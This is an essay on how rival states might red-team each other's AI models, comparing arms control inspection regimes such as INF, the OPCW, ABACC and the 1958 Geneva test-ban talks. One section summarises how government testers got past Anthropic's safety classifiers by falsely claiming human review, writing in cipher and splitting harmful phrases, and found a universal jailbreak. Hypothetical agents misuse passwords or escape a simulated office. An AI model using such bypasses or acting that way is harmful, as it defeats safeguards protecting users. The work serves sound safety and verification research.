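As business rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic face a smaller version of the same problem. In the summer of 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, as Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reported.

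OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a formal arrangement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Wallstreetcn's Chinese summary of the story, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. Each company would have tested the other's commercial models through their programming interfaces, looking for weaknesses and potential dangers, without access to unreleased models. The agreement would have been legally binding, and both companies would have promised not to retain the other's data.

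It is not publicly known why the deal failed. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quotes coverage saying that the companies abandoned it "for unknown reasons" after reaching the contract stage. Ehsan suggests that they feared distillation and the loss of trade secrets. Those fears would be a more plausible explanation if the draft had covered unreleased models, since paying customers could already query the commercial ones. Elon Musk has pointed to legal liability, which could be "enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had warned it of a danger. This explanation better fits a binding agreement, which would put warnings in writing, but there is no evidence that liability caused the deal to fail. The companies kept cooperating on safety, and in mid-September OpenAI said it was working on safety measures with Anthropic and Google DeepMind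 (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026).

The promise not to retain data would not meet Daley's standard, because neither company could easily check that the other had honored it. Companies can at least sue over a broken promise, but a state that caught its rival keeping data would have no court that both states accepted. Deleting everything would also make it impossible to replay a successful attack. The tester could instead leave the record of each successful attack with the host and keep only its digital fingerprint, which would show whether the host had later altered the record.

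Anthropic gave METR far more access that same year than the draft would have given OpenAI, even though AI companies also want limits on evaluators who work inside them. This is some evidence that hosts will let a neutral auditor see more than a competitor. But METR is American, so we can infer little from this case about how Beijing or Washington would treat an auditor that both could accept.

A state might be more willing to admit such an auditor if the auditor kept what it learned confidential. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, suggests that developers may be more willing to declare their computing hardware if they can do so privately to a central authority, as states do with the IAEA. Iran's complaints show that this works only while the host trusts the authority to keep its information confidential.

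A host state might well offer a rival's experts access to released models through the ordinary interface, which is close to what OpenAI and Anthropic offered each other. This would expose little that the rival could not already get, and it could still uncover serious flaws in products that millions of people use. But it would leave out unreleased models, where a dangerous new ability would appear first.

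## Whom have arms control treaties used as inspectors?

Under arms control treaties, pairs of states nearly always sent their own people to inspect each other's missile plants and chemical factories, but larger groups of states often used an international body.

The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) at Uppsala University keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements made between 1817 and 2021. The centre found no oversight for 40% of the weapons these agreements regulate. In April 2026, researchers at an event run by the centre analysed the 99 verification mechanisms the database records for 1959 to 2015. A mechanism is one way of checking compliance, such as a type of inspection, so a treaty can contain several.

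| Inspectors | Bilateral mechanisms | Multilateral mechanisms | Mechanisms for challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parties' own | 58 of 61 | 20 of 38 | 4 of 13 |
| An international body's | 3 of 61 | 18 of 38 | 9 of 13 |

In multilateral agreements, 53% of mechanisms used the parties' own inspectors, 26% used a body that the treaty created, and 21% used an existing outside body. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* and Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari's *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* both report these percentages for 99 mechanisms, but the first counts 31 agreements and the second counts 33. Neither explains the difference.

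The last column covers challenges, which are checks on a suspected violation rather than routine visits. About 43% of the international bodies' mechanisms were for challenges, compared with 5% of those that relied on the parties' own inspectors.

The parties' own inspectors tended to examine particular items closely, while international inspectors more often had access to whole areas. By analogy, a rival might examine one AI model in depth, and an international body might search the company for undeclared models. But the difference may only reflect each treaty's purpose, since counting missiles requires a close look at them and showing that a country has no hidden weapons programme requires a broad search.

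### Why rivals usually inspect each other

Andersson Sundén and colleagues emphasise the number of parties. Two states need only one arrangement between them, but without a shared inspectorate the 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention would need 18,528, one for each pair. The number of parties cannot be the whole explanation, because just over half of multilateral mechanisms used the parties' own inspectors. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let more than 30 states fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another, with a quota of flights for each.

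Distrust could also explain the pattern, since a government that fears being cheated wants inspectors who answer to it, but distrust can just as easily lead a government to keep all inspectors out. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on satellites and other intelligence to check their 1963 test ban and the missile agreements of the 1970s. The two countries accepted a full system of on-site inspections only in 1987, when relations were improving.

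A third explanation is selection, because the database contains only treaties that states managed to agree on. The two powers did consider international inspectors for nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control, and a UN commission argued about where inspectors could go and what they could measure until the Soviet Union got its own bomb in 1949. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how the agency could check surplus weapons material without learning weapons secrets. They developed equipment for it, but political interest faded before they put the system into use. The figure of 58 out of 61 excludes such failures, so it cannot show how often rivals wanted a neutral inspector but failed to agree on one.

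The most common kind of inspector is not necessarily the best. The database records what treaties allow, so a right that nobody uses counts as much as one that inspectors use every day. A few very detailed treaties can also dominate the count. To compare how well the two kinds of inspector work, we would need to know how many violations each caught and missed, and the missed ones usually stay secret. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that the world learned the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, only because defectors revealed it.

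### Living outside a rival's missile plant

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. To check that production had stopped, each could station up to 30 of its own inspectors around the clock outside one of the other's plants. The Americans went to Votkinsk, in the Soviet Union, and the Soviets to Magna, Utah.

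The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, required inspectors to be citizens of the country that sent them. The host had 20 days to reject any proposed inspector. Its escorts examined the inspectors' equipment on arrival. The escorts also took any photographs, using the inspectors' instant cameras so that each side got a print. Someone from each side signed every measurement. The inspectors reported monthly in both languages, and the host could add comments.

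An official American history published by the Federation of American Scientists describes how this worked in Utah. The plant still made rocket motors, and 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Americans built a two-mile fence around it and a single exit road for large loads. Soviet inspectors there used a tape measure and a rod to check for anything as big as the first stage of the banned Pershing II missile. The size limits were initially 3.68 metres in length and 1.02 metres in diameter. If a vehicle was too small to hold such a stage, the inspectors had no right to look further.

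Votkinsk was harder to monitor. The plant had assembled the banned SS-20 missile and now assembled the permitted SS-25, whose first stage looked much the same from outside. The Americans could have only eight missile canisters opened a year, so they also wanted to X-ray each departing railcar and measure the missile's second stage.

By January 1990 the X-ray machine was ready, but Soviet officials objected to its safety procedures and to storing its data on magnetic tape. They may have feared that the tapes would reveal more than a missile's dimensions. On March 1 the American commander asked to scan a railcar, and the Soviets refused. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans watched the car for over a week before the Soviets removed it. The Americans had its canister opened instead, but two more cars then left without being X-rayed. US Secretary of State James Baker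 protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries spent five days at the plant revising the procedures, and the machine was running by the end of March.

Reciprocity probably helped settle the dispute quickly. The two governments constantly compared how each treated the other's inspectors, and a Soviet refusal at Votkinsk could have led to an American one in Utah. AI testers would need a similar way to settle disputes on the spot, because a host could object to a new test tool just as the Soviets objected to the X-ray machine.

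Up to 23 of the 30 Americans at Votkinsk worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services. An American team testing Chinese AI would probably need private specialists too, and some of them might have worked for the Chinese developer's competitors.

These inspections ended on May 31, 2001, according to DTRA, the American defence agency that took them over. The treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations. The main American complaint was about a cruise missile that Washington says Russia began testing years after the inspectors left Votkinsk. The collapse is therefore poor evidence of how well the inspectors at the gate did their job.

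### The chemical weapons inspectorate

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses international civil servants as inspectors. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, employs about 100 of them. Member states declare their chemical weapons and certain chemical plants. The inspectors watch the weapons being destroyed and check that the plants are not making more. They usually visit a plant no more than three times in ten years.

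Inspectors can analyse samples in a mobile laboratory or send them to outside laboratories, which must keep passing proficiency tests to stay on the approved list. In these tests, only the organisers know what the samples contain. AI auditors could be tested in the same way, using models with planted flaws.

Any member can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state cannot refuse, although the organisation's Executive Council can block the request within 12 hours by a three-quarters vote. The accusing state may send an observer. Before the inspectors enter, the accused state may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers.

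According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection in the 28 years since the convention came into force. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states tend not to use such rights when a great power backs the suspect. An accuser also risks looking foolish if the inspectors find nothing. The OPCW has instead investigated the use or threat of chemical weapons through specially arranged missions, including in Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

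If an AI agreement required a state to formally accuse its rival before demanding a test, states might not use that right either. Regularly scheduled tests would avoid the problem because they would not require an accusation.

The OPCW's report also lists mundane obstacles. By the end of May 2025, 20 members had not given adequate information about visas for inspectors, and 107 had no record of which radio frequencies the inspectors could use. AI testers could similarly lose weeks waiting for accounts, computing power or security passes.

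Most inspectors may serve no more than seven years, which makes it hard for the organisation to keep the right mix of skills. In November 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors, and it reports a noticeable improvement. Turnover can stop inspectors from growing too close to their hosts, which was presumably also the aim of the limit on repeat audits in Gujarat. But it also removes people just as they become good at the work.

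### Measuring missiles and inventing attacks

The inspectors in Utah knew what kind of missile they were looking for and its size. They could check every large load that left the plant, and anyone who measured a load would have got the same answer. A red team has to work out what might make a model fail, and it can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Finding no banned missile for a month was therefore much stronger evidence than a month of failed attacks on a model would be.

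Inspection rules would also work badly for red-teaming. Mayhew and colleagues explain that inspection protocols forbid whatever they do not explicitly allow, which protects the host's secrets. If a red team had to list its attacks in advance, the host could train the model to resist those attacks without fixing the underlying weakness. An agreement could limit the team's tools, hours and subject matter, but would have to let the team choose its own questions.

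Inspectors under these treaties could also miss a few missiles without upsetting the balance between the two sides. Mayhew and colleagues point out that hiding 10% of an arsenal matters much less when the limit is 4,000 warheads than when it is 100. But a single flaw that AI testers miss may be in every copy of a model, so an attacker who finds it could use it against millions of users at once.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that sarin has no civilian use, whereas the same computer chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An AI inspector must judge whether an ability is dangerous, not just whether a substance is present. They also note that the 1997 chemical inspection procedures still largely work, while AI changes so much every 6 to 24 months that its test procedures would need constant revision.

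Hiring would be difficult too. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, and that of senior engineers working on frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million. OPCW's 2026 advertisement for the head of its verification division, *Director, Verification (D-2) (Re-opened)*, lists a salary of about $16,000 a month, or roughly $190,000 a year. The OPCW had reopened the vacancy to attract more candidates. A treaty body could pay more than the usual UN rates, borrow staff from AI companies or hire a private auditor, but borrowed staff might feel loyal to the company they expected to return to. National governments also pay less than AI companies, so rival states would have trouble hiring experts too.

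The arms control analogy fits the tasks around a red-team test better than the test itself. Inspectors could count chips, seal a room, or check that the model under test has the same digital fingerprint as the one the developer has deployed. Both sides can confirm the results, and the work does not require people who can invent attacks.

### A new inspectorate or mutual inspection?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty. They argue that a neutral secretariat solves the problem of coordinating many countries and makes findings harder to dismiss as political. They also think AI will need a lot of remote monitoring, which international bodies in the database used eight or nine times as often as the parties' own inspectors did.

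Their inspectorate would continuously monitor data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing for unusual activity. It would send inspectors when something looked wrong and make routine visits to the most important sites. Unusual computing activity could automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no state would have to accuse another.

This is a reasonable design for finding undeclared data centres, but it does not settle who would attack-test the models. A dangerous flaw in a declared model would not show up in its electricity use. The coordination argument is also weak for an agreement between only the United States and China. *Who Watches?* recommends that governments begin with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories while preparing for an international inspectorate.

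The main evidence for mutual inspection comes from *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026), which scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification rules. The score mainly reflects the number of mechanisms, the depth of access, how automatically inspections start and how much of a weapon's life cycle the rules cover. Three treaties under which Washington and Moscow inspected each other scored highest (START I with 59, New START with 57 and the INF Treaty with 54). The 2015 Iran deal, which relied on IAEA inspectors, scored 49. The Biological Weapons Convention scored only 19, although the weapons it bans are extremely dangerous.

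Wan and colleagues credit "political symmetry", meaning each side had the same incentive and ability to demand strict checks from the other. The Iran deal's score suggests that international inspectors can also work under strict rules when powerful states insist on them. However, the scores measure written rules, and the researchers chose the weights themselves.

Mutual inspection can also start quickly. American inspectors reached Votkinsk less than seven months after the INF Treaty was signed, while the Chemical Weapons Convention took more than four years to come into force after it opened for signature. An AI agreement that took four years to start would cover models very different from those its negotiators had in mind.

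But mutual inspection can stop just as quickly. Inspections under New START paused during the Covid-19 pandemic, and Russia halted them in August 2022. It suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, and the United States later revoked Russian inspectors' visas. The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. After the suspension, both governments had promised to keep to the treaty's limits, and their satellites could still count missile silos. If AI testers had to leave, neither government would have a comparable way to check its rival's unreleased models.

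## Can a mixed team of rivals and neutrals work?

If the rival's experts left over a dispute, the neutral members of a mixed team might be able to stay and finish the test. A mixed team could also include witnesses the relying state trusts, while the neutral members could assure everyone else that those witnesses had not fabricated anything.

Governments have tried three ways of mixing inspectors. Two rivals can run a joint agency, neutrals can inspect while a rival observes, or an agreement can give each bloc a quota of places on one team.

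### Argentina and Brazil's joint agency

In the 1980s Argentina and Brazil each had a secret uranium enrichment programme, and each worried that the other wanted a bomb. Since 1991 they have inspected each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency, ABACC. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Designing and Implementing Bilateral Inspections in Argentina and Brazil* includes a participant's account that the original plan was for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other, without a joint agency. The two countries exchanged lists of facilities and nuclear material in January 1991 and began inspections before they signed the formal agreement that July.

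Brazilians inspect the Argentine sites and Argentines inspect the Brazilian ones. Inspectors collect their equipment and metal seals from the agency, the site's operator accompanies them throughout, and afterwards they enter their findings in the agency's database. They also make the first evaluation of their own results. Dias (2024) explains that the frequency of visits depends on factors such as the type and quantity of nuclear material at the site, so a visit does not imply an accusation.

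ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) reports 49 inspections in Argentina and 59 in Brazil that year, with no evidence that either country had broken the agreement. ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) reports 112 inspections in total. Inspection effort rose by 60% because Brazil was moving used fuel out of one of its reactors.

The two countries share the agency, but the inspectors sent to each country all come from the other. An AI version might keep the test tools and logs at a joint office, and send Chinese experts to American laboratories and American experts to Chinese ones. The experts would still have a rival's motives and suspicions and see the host's secrets. Brazil hid its centrifuge design from inspectors at its Resende enrichment plant by putting panels in front of the machines.

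ABACC has lasted 35 years, but it started in unusually good conditions. The two presidents had toured each other's once-secret enrichment plants in 1987 and 1988, before the agency existed. Neither country had a bomb, and both had civilian governments that wanted better relations. The IAEA also inspects the same sites, so other countries do not have to rely on ABACC alone. Washington and Beijing would trust each other much less at the start, and they would have much more to hide.

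### Letting the rival watch

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* keeps nationals of both the accusing and the accused state off the inspection team. The accusing state may send an observer instead. Under the Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the accused state should normally accept the observer but can refuse, and the final report must record a refusal.

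The host decides how much of the site the observer sees. The observer can make recommendations, which the team can ignore. The team must keep the observer informed of what it does and finds. The host must provide a way to contact the accusing state's embassy at any time during the inspection. Afterwards, both states can send the organisation their assessments of the report.

As of 2025, no state had used these careful rules or any other part of the challenge procedure. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has a similar rule and allows up to three observers, but it has never come into force, so no real inspections have taken place under it either.

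A rival state's observer at an AI test could confirm that a neutral team spent its time on serious attacks, which is hard to tell from a report that lists no flaws. But if the observer could see the model's answers and describe them to Beijing through the embassy, a hundred experts there could work out what to try next and have the observer recommend it. The host would then, in effect, be letting a large rival team test the model. If the observer could neither contact home nor see the answers, little would leak, but the observer could report only that the neutrals appeared to be working. A possible compromise is to let the observer read the full log in a closed room at the end of each day, without taking anything out.

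Under the Open Skies Treaty, when one member flew over another's territory to photograph it, monitors from the host country were on board. The host could also insist on supplying the aircraft. The treaty limited how much detail the cameras could capture, and the host could examine them before take-off. The host received a copy of the pictures, so it knew exactly what the visitors had photographed. Other members could buy copies, which made it hard for anyone to misrepresent the pictures to third states.

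An AI agreement could borrow two ideas from the Open Skies Treaty by limiting the number of queries and giving both sides the same log. But sharing logs carries a risk that sharing photographs of airfields does not, because a successful attack recorded in the log may also work on other models. Shared data also did not prevent arguments about access. The United States left the treaty in 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and Russia left a year later.

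### How Geneva tried to divide a team

In October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began talks in Geneva on banning nuclear tests. They planned a worldwide network of 160 to 170 control posts with seismographs and other instruments, and teams that would visit sites of suspicious tremors. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) follows the long argument over who would staff the posts and teams.

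The Western governments wanted technical staff from anywhere except the host country, because they feared that in a crisis the host's nationals would be loyal to their own government. The Soviet Union replied that the big international organisations already had mostly Western staff. The US State Department's *Telegram Supnu 121 From Geneva* contains the Soviet counter-proposal of December 1958. The host's own specialists would run each post, and one or two "controllers" from the other side would watch them. The controllers would put their seals on the recording instruments and be present whenever anyone removed the records. The host's chief and the other side's chief controller would both sign each report, and a controller who disagreed would say so in it.

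Over the next three years the two sides moved much closer together.

| Date | Proposed by | Who would do the work |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1958 | The West | Control posts: international technical staff, none from the host |
| December 1958 | Soviet Union | Control posts: up to 30 specialists from the host, watched by one or two controllers from the other side |
| July 1959 | The West | Control posts: one third Soviet, one third American or British, one third from other countries |
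| December 1959 | Soviet Union | The same, with the last third split equally between Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted states |
| August 1961 | United States | Inspection teams: half from the other side, including the leader, and half from uncommitted states |

By the end of 1959, the Soviet Union and the Western governments were arguing about roughly ten people at each post. The Soviet Union feared that the head of the organisation would fill the last third of the staff with Western allies, giving the West a two-to-one majority. The Western governments answered that countries change sides and that some fit no category. They also wanted a foreigner to head each post, while the Soviet Union wanted someone from the host country.

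In March 1961 the Soviet Union reopened the question of who should run the organisation, which had seemed nearly settled. It wanted to replace the single head with a "troika", a council of three drawn from the Soviet bloc, the West and the neutral states, who would have to act in agreement. The Soviet Union was angry at how the UN's Secretary-General had handled the crisis in the Congo, and no longer trusted any individual to be neutral. The Western governments refused, because a council that needed every member's consent might never act.

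The American offer of August 1961 is the closest precedent for a team of rivals and neutrals. The negotiators never discussed it, because the Soviet Union announced the same evening that it would resume nuclear testing. Jacobson and Stein judge that by mid-1960 the control organisation was no longer the main obstacle to a treaty, and that further compromises looked possible. So the failure at Geneva does not show that rivals cannot agree on a mixed team, though it suggests that agreement can take a long time.

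The team might not have worked. Some critics thought that mixing impartial and rival inspectors gave a cheating state plenty of ways to obstruct them.

In April 1962, eight non-aligned states proposed a small commission of highly qualified scientists, possibly from countries like their own. The commission would analyse data from each country's own monitoring posts, and governments could invite it to visit the site of a suspicious event. Both sides said they accepted the proposal as a basis for talks, then disagreed about what it meant. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Tenth Meeting* (1962), the British delegate took the proposal to include international posts and inspection. The Soviet delegate accepted visits by invitation, and later argued that the eight states wanted national posts instead of international ones.

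According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, the Soviet delegation would not discuss other details, including who would sit on the commission, until the United States accepted inspection by invitation only. The 1963 treaty had no control organisation.

Negotiators on AI could avoid this by agreeing on what testers may demand before arguing about who the testers are. Nationality quotas might be harder to apply to AI than they were to seismology, since many leading researchers were born in China, trained in the United States and may have worked in both countries.

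### What allies have done together

American and British government testers have attacked Anthropic's safeguards together. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes their tests of its classifiers, filters that check conversations for attempts to get dangerous help. The testers got past early versions by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the exchange, writing requests in cipher, and breaking harmful phrases into innocent-looking pieces. They also found a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many kinds of forbidden request, which led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of just patching it.

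Anthropic gave them versions of the model with no safeguards, details of how the filters worked, a list of known weaknesses and live readings of the filters' scores. Anthropic says this access made the testing more effective. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* reports that OpenAI also shared non-public tools and details of its safeguards.

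In its account, Anthropic credits the findings to "government red-teamers" without saying which institute found what. At OpenAI, the Americans focused on agent hijacking and the British on safeguards against biological misuse. Neither case can show whether the two institutes found more together than either would have alone.

In the first joint exercise of the international network of AI safety institutes, in November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 model on academic knowledge, invented answers and several languages. They found that small differences in method could noticeably change the results. Allies can treat such differences as a technical problem, but rivals would probably suspect each other of cheating. Rivals would therefore need to agree on settings, such as how many attempts the model gets, before anyone saw a score.

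Cooperation between allies is weak evidence of how rivals would behave. The United States and Britain share some of their most sensitive intelligence, and neither has much to gain by inventing failures in the other's models or hiding a flaw to exploit later. What Anthropic gave the two institutes would also be an excellent guide for an attacker.

Even allies can lose access. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, report that the US government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June and was still limiting the more capable one to approved American users in July. Anthropic's chief executive had already refused a Chinese think tank's request to use an earlier version. MacCarthy and Schonander think Chinese access to the best American models should not be on the agenda, and quote another analyst who calls the idea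 "politically radioactive".

### Proposals for joint exercises

Several people have nevertheless proposed that the two countries work together on red-teaming. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) suggests private exercises between two or more governments, modelled on diplomatic war games. Participants would watch how a model behaved in a controlled setting, and might later exchange attack prompts if they came to trust each other. Two of the four writers worked at OpenAI. Daniel Castro, in an opinion piece summarised by the American think tank ITIF, also lists red-team testing as something the two countries could do together without common laws.

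Chinese experts have made similar suggestions. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the Chinese AI safety newsletter aisafetychina, collects their views from around the time of the Trump–Xi summit in May 2026. Xiao proposes joint or parallel scenario exercises. Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, wants the two sides to exchange red-teaming methods, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone.

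MacCarthy and Schonander would also exchange testing methods, but they do not want either side's testing to depend on concessions from the other. Their plan would be the easiest to start, and it would not create a mixed team.

None of these proposals explains who would control a joint session. The two countries could work this out by practising on one open-weight model from each, since the hosts would have little to lose. The testers would still reveal some of their methods to each other, but they could limit this by using attacks that are already public.

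### One mixed test, from start to finish

Suppose an American company has built an agent but not yet released it. The company claims that, in a simulated office, the agent uses a password without permission in at most one run in 1,000. The test team follows the 1961 formula, with four Chinese experts and four from neutral countries. Company engineers keep the system running, and American officials observe. Unlike in 1961, a neutral chairs the team, because the Americans would be very unlikely to let a Chinese official run the session.

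**Who picks the attacks?** It would be better to give the Chinese and neutral halves of the team 40% of the runs each, to use as they like, and keep the last 20% for following up whatever either half finds, than to require everyone's consent for each attack. The host could refuse an attack only if it might affect real systems. If the Chinese, the neutrals and the Americans all had to consent, and each objected to one in five attacks independently, only about half would go ahead (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%), and the objections would probably fall on the most promising ones.

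Because the two halves of the team share the runs, each searches for half as long. On the earlier assumptions, this raises the share of flaws missed from 20% to 45% for the rival and from 50% to 71% for the neutral (the square roots of 0.2 and 0.5). Together the two halves would miss 0.45 × 0.71, or about 32%. The table keeps the earlier prior of 30% and false-report rate of 2%.

| Team | Flaws caught | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
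|---|---|---|
| Rival alone | 80% | 8% |
| Neutral alone | 50% | 18% |
| Half rival, half neutral, same total hours | 68% | 12% |
| The same, with the rival keeping its best attacks at home | 55% | 16% |
| Half rival, half neutral, twice the hours | 90% | 4% |

So a mixed team does worse than a rival alone unless it gets more time. These figures do not account for rivals and neutrals having different ideas, which would help the mixed team, or for flaws that are hard for anyone to find, which would make the extra hours less useful.

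The Chinese experts should type their own attacks, because a good attacker decides what to try next after reading the last answer. A neutral sits beside them, and the system logs every attempt, so nobody can leave out the failures. But the Chinese experts know that American engineers and four neutrals will see everything they type, so they may hold back their best attacks. If this lowers their own detection rate from 80% to 60%, as in the fourth row of the table, the mixed team is only slightly better than a neutral one.

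Everyone at the keyboards sees the outputs, but the host could let only the neutrals examine the weights, in another room. On the earlier leakage figures, the host would then lose 10 for certain through the rival's black-box access and have a 20% chance of losing another 40 through the neutrals, for an expected loss of 18. If two weeks of eating and working together raised that chance to 40%, the expected loss would be 26. If the whole team could examine the weights, the host would lose the full 50.

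The neutrals also have to avoid revealing what they saw inside the model when the team plans its next attack. A suggestion like "Try asking in the voice of an auditor" might be a lucky guess, or it might be based on what they saw.

**Who can stop the session?** The host needs an emergency switch because an agent under attack might break out of the simulated office. But the host could also use the switch to interrupt testers who are getting close to a flaw. One rule might be that anyone can pause the test for up to two hours, the test is extended by the time lost, and only the chair can end it early. If the host cuts off access anyway, the report would include the point at which the test stopped.

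**Who signs the report?** The team could borrow from the Soviet proposal of 1958. Both halves of the team and the host could sign a log of the model version, the prompts, the answers and the number of attempts. Each half would write its own verdict, and the host could add a reply. A single verdict by majority vote would risk deadlock, as happened in the evenly split Korean commission, and a neutral chair with a tie-breaking vote would face heavy pressure from both governments.

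Some disputes between the rivals and the neutrals would be about numbers. Suppose the agent misuses the password twice in 1,000 runs. An agent that failed once per 1,000 runs on average would do at least that badly about 26% of the time, so two failures are weak evidence that the true rate is higher, and the team should run several thousand more tests. Five failures would be much stronger evidence, because such an agent would fail at least that often only about 0.4% of the time. The team would have to agree on these rules before testing, or each half would choose the rule that favored the conclusion it wanted.

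Disputes about meaning would be harder. Suppose a simulated manager tells the agent to "do whatever it takes", and the agent uses the password. The Chinese experts call this a failure, while the company says the manager gave permission. Repeating the test cannot settle that disagreement. The team could send the case to graders who do not know which country built the model, but they might disagree too. The best remaining option is probably to publish both verdicts with the log, so that governments with no stake in the result could at least see what the argument was about.

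If a mixed team tested an American model and found no flaws, Beijing would hear that partly from its own experts. Washington would have neutral witnesses if the Chinese experts exaggerated their findings. But adding neutrals would not reduce what the Chinese experts saw, so a host that would refuse a rival team for fear of leaks has little reason to accept a mixed one.

If the Chinese government recalled its experts on the sixth day, the neutrals could continue if the agreement allowed it and the host still let them in. Beijing would then have a report that its own experts had half finished and that neutrals it might not trust had completed. It could still learn something from the log if it had agreed to accept one that its experts had signed only until they left.

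## Can a neutral run attacks that the rival designs?

On a mixed team, the rival's experts see everything that appears on the screen. If a neutral ran the attacks instead, those experts could design them at home. Chinese experts in Beijing, for example, would write attacks on an American model, and the neutral would run them and tell both governments only what they had agreed to learn. The host would expose far less, and the rival would still choose what to test. But the rival would have to choose its attacks before seeing how the model responds, which makes flaws harder to find.

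### How a sealed test would work

Take the office agent again, whose developer claims that it uses a password without permission in at most one run in 1,000. A sealed test of this claim could have five steps:

1. The two governments agree on what counts as misuse, how many runs there will be, and what the neutral will release, perhaps only the number of failures.
2. Both sides commit themselves. The rival gives the neutral its attacks in a locked file and gives the host a digital fingerprint of each attack, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes the attack. The host hands over fingerprints of its model, including the weights, standing instructions and safety filters.
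3. The neutral screens the attacks and rejects any that would extract secrets instead of testing the claim.
4. The neutral checks the model and the attacks against their fingerprints, runs the attacks and grades the results.
5. The neutral announces the agreed result and locks away the full log in case of a dispute.

After the second step, the host cannot swap in a model trained to resist these attacks, and the rival cannot later pretend that it sent different attacks. The rival should add a long random number to each attack before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, a host that suspected the rival of using a well-known prompt could fingerprint that prompt itself and check for a match.

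Screening takes the most judgement. A prompt that asks the agent to recite its standing instructions is easy to spot. A request for the probability of each possible next word looks routine, but Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that these probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. If the rival also supplies the grading software, it could write a program that records a "failure" whenever a certain digit of the weights is 1. The rival could then read part of the weights from what look like ordinary test results.

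The neutral's test log needs to be protected from both governments. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes encrypting data such as a new model's weights with two keys, one from each side, so that neither can read it alone. The neutral could encrypt its test log in the same way. If the host disputed three failures, both governments could decrypt those three entries for a referee. The host would need to see them anyway to repair the agent. Each attack revealed this way would lose its value for future tests.

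### Should the neutral be a person or a chip?

Bucknall and colleagues consider a trusted human intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer has to give up some control, and both sides have to find someone trustworthy and unbiased. A person can notice an odd attack that no rule anticipated and explain why a borderline answer counted as a failure. But they will also remember the rival's questions about biological weapons and the host's confidential instructions.

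Both sides can inspect a program down to the last byte and confirm that it keeps and sends nothing beyond what the job requires (Harack 2026, *AI Verification*), but nobody can inspect a human this way.

The program still needs a computer that neither side can spy on or tamper with, which secure enclaves attempt to provide. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which it uses to sign messages. As the enclave starts, it fingerprints each layer of software and signs the list. Both sides can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compare the fingerprints with those of the software they approved. They send in their secrets only after these checks. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave shuts down. Whoever runs the machine can turn it off but should not be able to read what is inside.

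Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, illustrate this with two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without disclosing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that compares two numbers, check that the enclave is running it, and each enter their balance. An AI test is harder because the programs may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list could include adding two arrays of numbers, but not opening a network connection.

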